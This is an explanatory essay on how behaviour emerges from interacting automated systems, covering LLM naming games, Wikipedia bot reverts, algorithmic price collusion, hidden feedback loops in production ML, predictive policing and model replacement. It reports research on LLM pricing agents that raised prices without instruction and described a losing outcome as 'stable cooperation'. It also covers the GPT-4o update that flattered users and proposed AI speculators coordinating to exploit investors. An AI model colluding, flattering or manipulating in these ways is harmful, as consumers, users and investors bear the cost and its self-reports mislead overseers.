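An agent's full table of responses, combined with the interaction rule, predicts what the group will do, but the agent's first choice does not. The university's announcement, by Shamim Quadir, is therefore too pessimistic when it states that no amount of testing single agents would reveal such outcomes and describes groups as inventing a bias from nothing. Every number in the table came from querying one model on its own. If the table treated "White" and "African" exactly alike, each would win about half the runs, so the created bias must come from uneven responses that appear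 once an agent has something to remember. Testers who looked only at the first choice would have missed these responses.

### How far the method reaches

The method works because the table is small. Five remembered encounters with ten words instead of two would give about 10 billion memory states, and ten remembered encounters with two words would give 1.4 million. Agents that negotiate in free text have no usable table. Flint and colleagues tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Created bias appeared again and grew with group size, but they had not yet established whether reversals also appear.

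The agents in each group were identical, and any agent could meet any other. Analyzing agents from several companies, each dealing with a few regular partners, would require a separate table for each model and a different equation. The four models came out in 2024 and early 2025 and are well behind current ones, so their biases may not carry over to newer models. "Bias" here means only a gap between individual and group preferences in this game.

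Another objection is that the models might be repeating published research on such games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised it in response to an earlier version of the experiment, in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They showed the rules to 14 LLMs, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and the best move after a match, which is to repeat it, but fewer correctly predicted how a whole group would end up. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that this risk does not rule out studying genuine group dynamics, which differ between models.

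The objection is serious for anyone who wants to use LLMs as stand-ins for people, but it matters much less here. A model may well have learned from textbooks to repeat a successful word, but that doesn't determine whether it favors "her" or "his". Wherever the table came from, the group's behavior still follows from the table and the pairing rule.

### The Wikipedia bots that seemed to fight

In the naming game, researchers used the agents' rules to explain group behavior they had already observed. On Wikipedia, the rules of individual bots showed that an earlier description of the whole system was mistaken. These bots are programs, run by volunteers, that do chores such as fixing links and removing vandalism. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined how often they reverted one another, which means restoring a page to the version before another bot's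 edit.

Tsvetkova and colleagues studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia over roughly its first ten years. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times, compared with 3 times for each human reverting other humans. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years. The researchers treated systematic reverts as a sign of conflict and concluded that bots interact as unpredictably and inefficiently as people. But they noted that bots edit far more than people do, and that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's.

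Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, looked at what the bots were supposed to be doing. Both had been Wikipedia volunteers for more than ten years. They read the bots' applications for approval, the discussions between their developers, and the notes the bots left with each edit.

One supposed fight was between Xqbot and DarknessBot over the page "Japan-United States relations". In 2008 an editor moved the article to a title with a longer dash, and the old title became a redirect, a page that sends readers to the new one. In February 2009 another editor put spaces around the dash, and Xqbot updated the redirect. Later that year a third editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. Both bots were running the same code and correctly updated the redirect to match the article's new title,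 but in the database DarknessBot appears to have undone Xqbot's work.

Both bots were responding to people who kept changing the title, not to each other. In Bedau's terms, those changes are an external condition. If Xqbot had made both updates, the page would have ended up the same, and Tsvetkova and colleagues would not have counted a revert, because they excluded bots' reverts of their own edits. The premise that the behavior depends on interactions between components is therefore false in this case.

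Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts between bots on articles in seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016. About 96% came from fixing redirects or maintaining links between languages. The median delay before a revert was 62 days, and in 94% of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on the same page. They estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

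Tsvetkova and colleagues had found that bots reverted each other more evenly than humans did. That finding is compatible with these figures because the researchers counted each pair's reverts across many pages. Two bots that both fix redirects will each undo the other's work on some pages without ever going back and forth on the same page.

The two datasets differ, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. In March 2013 alone, a bot named Addbot made 146,614 reverts on English Wikipedia as it removed old language links that a new central database had made redundant. Wikipedia's volunteers had approved the job in advance, and it took place after the earlier study's data ended. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves traced most of the disagreement to language links and believed that it had since stopped. In *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues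 accepted that such reverts rarely indicate direct conflict between bots.

Geiger and Halfaker did find some real conflicts between bots. FrescoBot shortened links that gave the same name twice, and Mathbot, which updated lists of mathematicians every day, put the longer form back. This lasted from April 2010 to October 2012, and nobody noticed for over two years. As with the fly book, anyone who compared the two rules could have predicted the result.

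The bots' official tasks would not have been enough to predict the most intense fight. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references whose web pages had disappeared, and AnomieBOT was supposed to repair broken references. A bug made CyberBot II delete part of the reference instead, while the note on each edit still read "Rescuing 1 sources". AnomieBOT restored the deleted part, and CyberBot II deleted it again. Although the bots were cooperating on paper, they reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. Such fights showed up in a statistic about the pair, an unusually high number of reverts between the same two bots on a single page.

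## Feedback between pricing algorithms

Wikipedia's bots followed rules that people had written and could look up. Pricing algorithms can instead learn from the profits they earn. Each algorithm's profits depend on the prices of rivals that are also learning, and the sellers may end up with high prices that nobody programmed. Economists have studied this mostly in simulated markets, with algorithms that use a simple method called Q-learning.

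### How a Q-learner sets a price

The best-known simulation is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar products, each costing 1 to supply, and set their prices at the same moment in every period. The share of customers who buy from the first seller is

*q*₁ = exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) / [exp(4(2 − *p*₁)) + exp(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1],

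where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. The seller's profit is (*p*₁ − 1)*q*₁. Each seller can choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97.

A Q-learner keeps a table of scores with a row for each situation and a column for each price. Here the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 scores. After each period, the algorithm revises one score:

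Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

- ***s*** is the situation the algorithm was in, and ***a*** is the price it charged.
- **Q(*s*, *a*)** is its estimate of all the profit, now and later, that follows from charging *a* in situation *s*.
- **π** is the profit it has just earned.
- ***s*′** is the new situation, and **max Q(*s*′, *a*′)** is the highest score in that row.
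- **δ** is the weight on the future. At 0.95, a profit next period counts for 95% of the same profit now.
- **α** is the learning rate, the weight given to new information. In the main experiment it is 0.15.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period and the first now tries 1.70. If the rival stays at 1.78, the first seller's profit rises from 0.323 to 0.345. Say the table held 6.40 for this move, and the best score in the new row is 6.20, because the rival has tended to cut its price after being undercut. The revised score is

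0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × (0.345 + 0.95 × 6.20) ≈ 6.375.

The price cut raised profit, but its score fell. The formula has no term for the rival's program, so the rival affects the score only through π and *s*′. The new score may change the first seller's next price, which then enters the rival's table in the same way.

The algorithm normally charges the price with the highest score in its current row, but it sometimes explores by picking a price at random. The chance of exploring starts at 100% and falls toward zero, reaching about 2% after a million periods.

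### High prices, and what follows a price cut

In the competitive equilibrium of a single period, both sellers would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 on each. Calvano and colleagues measured where the algorithms ended up between these two points:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

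A Δ of 0 is the competitive outcome and a Δ of 1 is full monopoly. Two sellers who both charge 1.78 have a Δ of 0.87.

The average Δ was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, with 1,000 sessions for each setting. It was 85% in the main experiment, and fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Nobody had told the algorithms to cooperate, and they had no way to communicate except through prices.

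Most economists call high prices collusion only if a scheme rewards sellers for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting. To look for such a scheme, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, and then let both algorithms set prices again. The rival cut its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the seller that made it, typically by 3% or 4%.

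Two variations supported the view that punishment sustained the extra profits. Algorithms made only modest ones when they had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish rivals, or when they gave little weight to the future.

### Punishment or incomplete learning?

One complaint is that the algorithms learn far too slowly to matter. A typical session needed 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 129 years at the 18 price changes a day that German petrol stations averaged in early 2024. *Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, adds that the sellers must commit to the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though another pricing rule would earn them more. It argues that so much coordination would itself suggest a cartel agreement.

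Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Prices began to rise long before the algorithms settled, and firms could do some of the training in advance. But that training carries over poorly. When the researchers paired algorithms from different sessions, Δ dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Their later paper cites Frick's work on a different type of learning algorithm, which learned to collude much faster than Q-learning.

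A deeper complaint is that the algorithms charge high prices because they have missed better options. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among algorithms with no memory, which cannot punish a rival for cutting its price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this outcome spurious collusion and trace it to how those algorithms explored. Every price started with a score that was far too high. Trying a price lowered its score, so the algorithm switched to others until the scores matched its actual profits. When memoryless algorithms explored at random instead, they almost always settled at 1.07, the lowest available price above the cost of 1. Algorithms that had memory and gave enough weight to future profits still earned over 80% of monopoly profits.

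This reply shows that some high prices are spurious, but it doesn't establish that the others are genuine. de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in nearly the same market, switched off learning, and examined the finished tables. They got the same pattern after a forced price cut: the rival cut too, and both prices returned in 98% of pairs. Then they ran several further tests:

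- **A forced price increase.** The rival responded to this with a cut as well, in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.
- **Every possible starting point.** In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same resting prices or the same cycle. Any disturbance would therefore end in a return, whatever caused it.
- **New partners.** When they paired algorithms from different runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price.
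- **The best possible deviation.** A one-period price cut did not pay in 92% of pairs. But the most profitable long-run plan against the partner's frozen table raised profit by 17.5% on average.

They conclude that prices stay high because neither algorithm tries the plans that would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives a similar result mathematically for its own model, in which prices stay fixed once experimentation ends.

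The price-increase test is weaker than it looks because textbook punishment strategies also respond to any departure from the agreed price, as Calvano and colleagues point out, though they find it puzzling that algorithms would learn this by trial and error. The best-deviation test matters more, but the two groups' results are hard to reconcile. In about half of the original sessions, both algorithms were playing a best response to each other at the prices they had reached, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. De Moraes and De Losso found only one such pair in 1,024. They believe the original test considered only one-step improvements, but the 2020 paper describes a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which should cover longer plans too. The training also differed, and when De Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule,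 the available gain was still 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to settle the question.

Before training, nobody could have worked out the final prices from the code. Calvano and colleagues described a mathematical solution as out of reach, and sellers with identical programs and settings reached different prices in different sessions. After training, researchers can look up what each algorithm would do in all 225 situations, force a deviation, and calculate what it costs, so the cause of the price path can be traced. Whether the pattern should be called punishment is still disputed. Training another few hundred pairs under the original rule would probably resolve much of this dispute.

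### German petrol stations

Outside a simulation, investigators rarely know which sellers use an algorithm. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) faced this problem when studying petrol stations in Germany. They inferred the adoption of pricing software from structural breaks, which are dates when a statistical pattern changes abruptly. For example, a station might suddenly go from changing its prices five times a day to changing them ten times. Most of the breaks occurred around 2017, when the software became widely available.

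A station might choose to adopt a pricing algorithm because its market is already changing. The researchers therefore relied on adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at a single station.

Adopting pricing algorithms raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. Assad's 2020 working paper estimated that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted and rose by 28% when both did. Across all stations with competitors, it estimated a 9% increase. These earlier estimates may have changed before publication.

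The pattern is good evidence that interaction matters. If the software had merely been better at estimating what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained as well. But the study can't show how the German margins rose. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or failed to learn that cuts would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues note that field studies of this kind usually cannot identify the mechanism. Forcing a price cut or pairing a program with a new partner would help to distinguish these explanations, but both tests require access to the programs.

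### High prices without threats

A competition authority that did get access to the code might search it for threats, such as an instruction to cut prices whenever a rival does. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that this search can fail. One of the paper's two sellers uses a *no-regret* algorithm, a standard type of learner whose average profit over many rounds is guaranteed to be almost as high as the best single fixed price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. The other seller draws its price from a fixed set of probabilities and never looks at its rival's prices.

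A small example shows why prices stay high. Suppose that the good costs nothing to supply, prices run from $1 to $100, and one customer per round buys from the cheaper seller. In a single round, competition would push the price down to $2 or less. Now let the fixed seller charge $100 in half of the rounds and $49 in the other half, at random. The learner has two serious options:

- At $48 it always makes the sale and earns $48 a round.
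- At $99 it makes the sale half the time and earns $49.50 a round on average.

The learner will therefore settle on $99. The fixed seller then makes the sale whenever it charges $49, which earns it an average of $24.50 a round. Customers pay $74 on average. If the fixed seller charged $98 every time, the learner would move to $97 and make every sale.

Neither program contains a threat. The fixed one cannot react to anything, and the learner only looks for the most profitable price. The learner's program can also be harmless when paired with a different program. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a stricter type of learner, one that could not have earned more by replacing any price it used with another in all the rounds when it used that price. Two sellers with algorithms of this type will end up at competitive prices. But if one of them faces a suitable fixed seller instead, prices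 near the monopoly level can be an equilibrium, even if both sellers are free to choose any algorithm.

This undermines the view that high prices require either threats or a failure to optimize. It also makes searching for intent less useful, because the high price depends on how the two algorithms are paired. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), which brought the subject to a wider audience, explains that regulators have traditionally relied on finding explicit collusion. Testing the sellers' conduct can work better than searching their code. In the example, an auditor could show that a price of $98 would have beaten the learner's $99 in every round. The fixed seller earned a quarter of what that price would have earned, yet kept its strategy. Other researchers have proposed measuring such missed opportunities as a sign of collusion. The fixed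 seller would fail this test, although in practice the learner would have responded to a steady price of $98.

The proof covers two sellers and a customer who always buys, and it guarantees only a low minimum price. The researchers' numerical results put the price at no less than about 74% of the monopoly level. Within those limits, the outcome is transparent, even in advance, to anyone who knows both algorithms, but an authority that examined each seller separately would miss it.

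Whether such prices should count as collusion depends partly on how collusion is defined. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes an argument by Abada and colleagues that high prices harm consumers whatever produced them. That is a good reason for regulators to monitor prices, but they still need to know the mechanism to choose a remedy, since a ban on threats would not affect the seller with the fixed probabilities.

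### Language models as sellers

A large language model does not need hundreds of thousands of periods of practice. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer claim to be the first to study autonomous collusion by LLM sellers experimentally. They put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods and told them to maximize long-run profit. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far they rose. The agents' written plans included concerns about starting a price war.

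Both sellers in that experiment ran on the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested sellers running on different models. Four sellers competed for 200 periods, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Each seller saw the last 20 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote itself a short plan and lesson for the next period. The sellers could not communicate, and their prompt did not mention coordination or undercutting. Lee ran eleven combinations of models 20 times each. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

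| Sellers | Δ | Δ expected from averaging | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 72% | | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 79% | | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 24% | | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −15% | | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 92% | 76% | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 35% | 29% | 2.06 | 1 |
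| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −4% | 32% | 1.55 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −11% | 4% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 40% | 1.41 | 5 |

The figure for four GPT sellers is negative because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. Anyone who judged that market by profits alone would have mistaken the result for fierce competition.

The expected values are averages of the results for markets with a single model, and they are poor predictions. Each gap is uncertain, and most could be due to chance, because there were only 20 runs per combination and seven comparisons. The evidence for a real difference is strongest for the market with one seller of each model.

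Lee attributes much of the pattern to how each model behaves over time. In every run, all Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all Claude sellers at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 periods, then nearly stopped reacting. After that, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the Gemini seller lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time. Prices in a market with two Gemini sellers therefore tend to start high and settle at a high level. The GPT sellers never stopped moving their prices slightly toward their rivals' prices. The rivals responded, and prices seldom settled.

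DeepSeek's sellers gained more from high prices than the Gemini sellers that kept prices high. In the market they shared, DeepSeek's sellers charged 1.79 on average and Gemini's charged 1.85. That six-cent difference was enough to give DeepSeek's sellers a Δ of 87%, against 59% for Gemini's.

Anyone who had tested only markets with a single model could not have predicted these outcomes. They can be partly explained afterwards because Lee could swap models while keeping the market and the prompt the same, and had a complete record of prices. The explanation of why Gemini raises prices is still an interpretation of that record. Making Gemini open at 2.00 in some runs would test it directly, but Lee did not report doing so. Lee also used the cheapest models from each company, with reasoning at the lowest setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

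The agents' own explanations would have been misleading. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half of the competitive profit. The sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave, although any of them could have earned far more by cutting its price.

### Trading programs

Financial markets might give algorithms a better opportunity to learn than shops do. Calvano and colleagues observed that millions of interactions can take place there within days or even hours, which weakens the objection that algorithms learn too slowly. They also cautioned that their analysis doesn't apply to financial markets as it stands, because supply and demand work differently there.

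Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Speculators who buy first can trigger purchases by these investors, then sell to them at a higher price. The feedback loop here includes the exploited investors, so the losses could fall on people who never used an algorithm.

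The work identifies a possibility, but it would be hard to show that it had happened in a real market. Programs that buy at the same moment may have learned to coordinate, or they may have received the same news. To distinguish these explanations, investigators could replay the episode with one program removed or one trade changed. They would need working copies of the programs, which trading records do not include.

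## Entanglement and hidden feedback loops in production machine learning

Unlike most investigators of a market, a company that runs every model behind its own website has working copies of all the programs involved. It also has their records and can switch off any model. Its engineers may still be unable to tell how changing one model will affect the rest. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google explained why in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is the extra work that building software quickly creates later. They argue that in machine learning this debt often lies in the system as a whole, where it is harder to detect than in the code.

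### Changing anything changes everything

The parts of a system are entangled when changing one changes what the others do. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and apply it to a model's inputs, its settings and the choice of training data.

Two inputs are enough to show the effect. Suppose a shop predicts a customer's spending, *y*, from the number of visits, *x*₁, and the minutes spent on its site, *x*₂. The shop standardizes both inputs, which means rescaling them to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, and the true relationship is

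*y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + noise.

A model with both inputs will give each a weight of 1. If an engineer removes the minutes and fits the model again, the weight on visits becomes

cov(*x*₁, *y*) / var(*x*₁) = (1 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.8.

The visits themselves haven't changed, but they now also serve as a proxy for the missing minutes. Accuracy drops only slightly at first, because visits alone capture 90% of the variation that the two inputs captured together. But if customers' habits change and minutes stop tracking visits, the weight of 1.8 is much too high, even if the formula for spending still holds. Leaving out the noise, the average squared error then rises from 0.36 to 1.64, whereas a model with both inputs would still have an error of zero.

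Anyone who knows the correlation can predict the 1.8, so this entanglement is not opaque. Similar algebra works for a linear model with any number of inputs. Neural networks have no comparable formula, so engineers usually have to retrain a network to find out what a change does.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests small training changes separately and then combines them. Each change in this update had looked beneficial, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after release.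 Its explanation was an early assessment, which could be better tested by retraining the model with one change left out at a time.

### Corrections and undeclared consumers

A *correction cascade* starts when a team needs a slightly different model and trains a second one to adjust the first one's output. Suppose a model overestimates delivery times to rural addresses by 10 minutes, and another team's model learns to subtract 10 minutes from those estimates. If the first team fixes its error, the final estimates become 10 minutes too low. When several corrections are stacked, improving any single model can make the whole system worse. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in LLM agents, where teams keep adding instructions such as "do not promise refunds" until the prompt is hard to edit safely.

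An *undeclared consumer* is a system that uses a model's output without the model owners' knowledge. For example, a marketing program that reads fraud scores from a shared log would behave differently after the fraud team recalibrated them. Similarly, an unlisted dependency on a database caused a major outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other companies' websites.

One of Cloudflare's models scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, a database query produced a file listing the model's inputs, normally about 60. The query did not specify which database to search, which was harmless while only one was visible. On 18 November 2025, engineers made a second one visible as part of a security improvement. Cloudflare (2025) explained that the query then returned duplicates, which pushed the file past a limit of 200 inputs and crashed the software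 that routes traffic. An older version of that software did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away real visitors.

### Loops that run through users

In a *direct feedback loop*, a model influences which data it is later trained on. For example, a lender finds out whether applicants repay only if its model approves them. In a *hidden feedback loop*, two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page where one model selects products and another selects reviews.

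Suppose a page shows either a cheap or a premium kettle, with either short or detailed reviews. Customers click at these rates:

| | Short reviews | Detailed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap kettle | 4% | 3% |
| Premium kettle | 2% | 6% |

Each model learns from a log of its own choices and the clicks that followed. When it retrains, it puts the option with the higher click rate on 90% of pages and the other on 10%. At the start, 90% of pages show the cheap kettle, and half have short reviews.

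If the product model retrains first, its log shows click rates of 3.5% for the cheap kettle and 4% for the premium one, so it switches to premium. The review model's new data then show 2.2% for short reviews and 5.7% for detailed ones, so it switches to detailed. The page's overall click rate is then 5.35%.

If the review model retrains first, the rates in its log are 3.8% for short reviews and 3.3% for detailed ones, so it favors short reviews. The rates in the product model's data are then 3.9% for the cheap kettle and 2.4% for the premium one, so the product model keeps the cheap kettle, and the page's rate ends up at 3.75%.

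Both models worked correctly, and the order of retraining decided the outcome. Neither team could discover this from its own log, because the other model's influence looks like customers' taste there. It would be obvious from a joint log of all four click rates, which a single company can create fairly easily. But Sculley and colleagues point out that hidden loops can also connect the trading models of two investment firms. Those firms are unlikely to share a log.

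### Predictive policing

Direct feedback loops are easier to analyze than hidden ones. Predictive policing programs use crime records to decide where to send officers, who then add to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two neighborhoods, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded incident in A and each black ball for one in B. Every day, the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching neighborhood, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same color. The goal is for each neighborhood's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

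If the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each color at the start, every split is equally likely, so one of two identical neighborhoods could easily end up with 90% of the patrols.

If an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, then B should get 52.4% of patrols. Instead, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B. When B's share of the balls is *b*, its expected share of new balls is

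0.11*b* / [0.11*b* + 0.10(1 − *b*)],

which is always larger than *b* unless one color is missing. It is 52.4% when *b* is 50%, and 62.3% when *b* is 60%.

The loop can be extremely slow. If the two neighborhoods start with equally large records, B's record must grow about 31-billion-fold before B gets 90% of patrols. It runs much faster if crime rates differ more or if old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with drug-crime data from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The two neighborhoods with the most recorded incidents had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved toward 100%.

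Residents' reports of crime weaken the loop because they do not depend on where officers go. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the formula in the paper gives the busier neighborhood 59.9% of patrols, which is only about three points too high.

The proposed correction is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover, each with a probability equal to its neighborhood's current share of patrols. Suppose neighborhoods A and B have equal crime rates, but A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%. A then contributes new records in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1, and B in proportion to 0.1 × 0.9, so their records grow equally. In the simulations, the corrected urn model appeared to settle at the true crime ratio. The correction also worked on a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing its internal workings. PredPol's predictions remained noisy but fluctuated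 around the correct ratio.

The third premise of the argument for opacity is false for this loop, because the mathematics gives the long-run result without running the system. The proof assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Akpinar and colleagues in which predictions based only on victims' reports were still biased, because people in some districts report less crime.

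Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to areas with many recent crimes. Both produced feedback loops, so the problem is not specific to the newer software. PredPol was more accurate in seven of eight settings. In some settings, patrols drifted toward White neighborhoods, unlike in earlier work on Oakland. The direction of the drift therefore depends on the city's data as well as the program.

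### Replacing one model in a pipeline

Many products now pass each request through several LLM calls. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a typical chain: a safety check, a step that classifies what the user wants, a rewrite of the query, an answer based on retrieved documents, and formatting. Companies often have to replace the models in such a chain. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering product, reports that providers force a change roughly every 12 months.

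In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the provider shut the old model down. Human reviewers classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a live product, so the 82% is not a breakage rate. About 8% of all the changes involved a silent failure. In one application, the error handling turned every failed request into the same answer, so the application identified every dog as a golden retriever. Applications with more parts needed more work. The median change added 6 lines of code for applications that only sent prompts, 63 for agents, and 155 for those that retrieved documents.

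A replacement model that runs without errors may still give different answers from the old one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked successive OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three tests, but performance got reliably worse on between 5% and 8.3% of the questions, meaning the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain. On the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when small differences in format were allowed. Format differences that a person might not notice can stop the next program in a pipeline from reading the answer.

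Xu and Wu chose difficult tests, so performance may drop less on routine requests. They also tested only single calls, and small losses can add up across a pipeline. If each of five steps got worse on an independent 5% of requests, about 23% of requests would be handled worse by at least one step.

Models can also depend on each other so that replacing them one at a time misses a better combination. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step system that had to find an entry in a table and then solve the sum in that entry, which required knowing whether 10.9 is larger than 10.11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but got the comparison wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got the comparison right but often picked the wrong entry. With Claude on the first step and Gemini on the second, the system scored 100%. But when it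 started with GPT-4o mini on both steps, replacing only one of the two models never improved its score.

Chen and colleagues found the right pair by having another LLM grade each step separately. This worked better here than testing only the final answers, which might have led an engineer to give up. They also observe that improving one step often improves the whole system. The table task was artificial and the models are now old. On four more realistic tests, mixing models raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points over the best single model.

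### How far versioning, isolation and monitoring help

Software engineers have standard remedies for such dependencies, and these solve part of the problem. One is *versioning*, which means keeping a fixed copy of a model or data source until a team has tested the new one. This prevents surprise changes, but the fixed copy goes out of date. Versioning is also less effective when another company hosts the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update a hosted model without changing the address that customers' programs use, and nobody can keep calling a model that its provider has shut down. Returning to an old version can also introduce errors. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, but going back lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

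*Isolation*, which means separating models so that teams can change them independently, works well for many purposes. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad and Arora, 2026) reports that at Salesforce, where one request can trigger three to five model calls, testing components separately cut the time for an experiment from weeks to hours. But isolation does not break a feedback loop that runs through customers, and separate models become entangled again once a system combines their outputs. Suppose three models vote on ten cases. The first is wrong on cases 1, 2 and 3, the second on 4 and 5, and the third on 6 and 7, so the majority is right every time. If the first model improves and is wrong only on cases 4 and 6, the majority gets both wrong.

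Monitoring can reveal that something has changed but may not reveal what. At Cloudflare, a faulty file alternated with good ones at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that the best predictor of which answers would get worse depended on the task and the update, so no one signal is a reliable warning for individual answers.

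Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, shows how changes can obscure one another even when one company has all the records. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 to three changes:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

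The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Weeks of tests had shown no harm from the instruction, but a wider set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The bug had passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. They later asked two of Anthropic's models to review the faulty code, giving them the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.6 missed the bug, and the newer Opus 4.7 found it.

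## Population-level effects of changing a recommender's ranking

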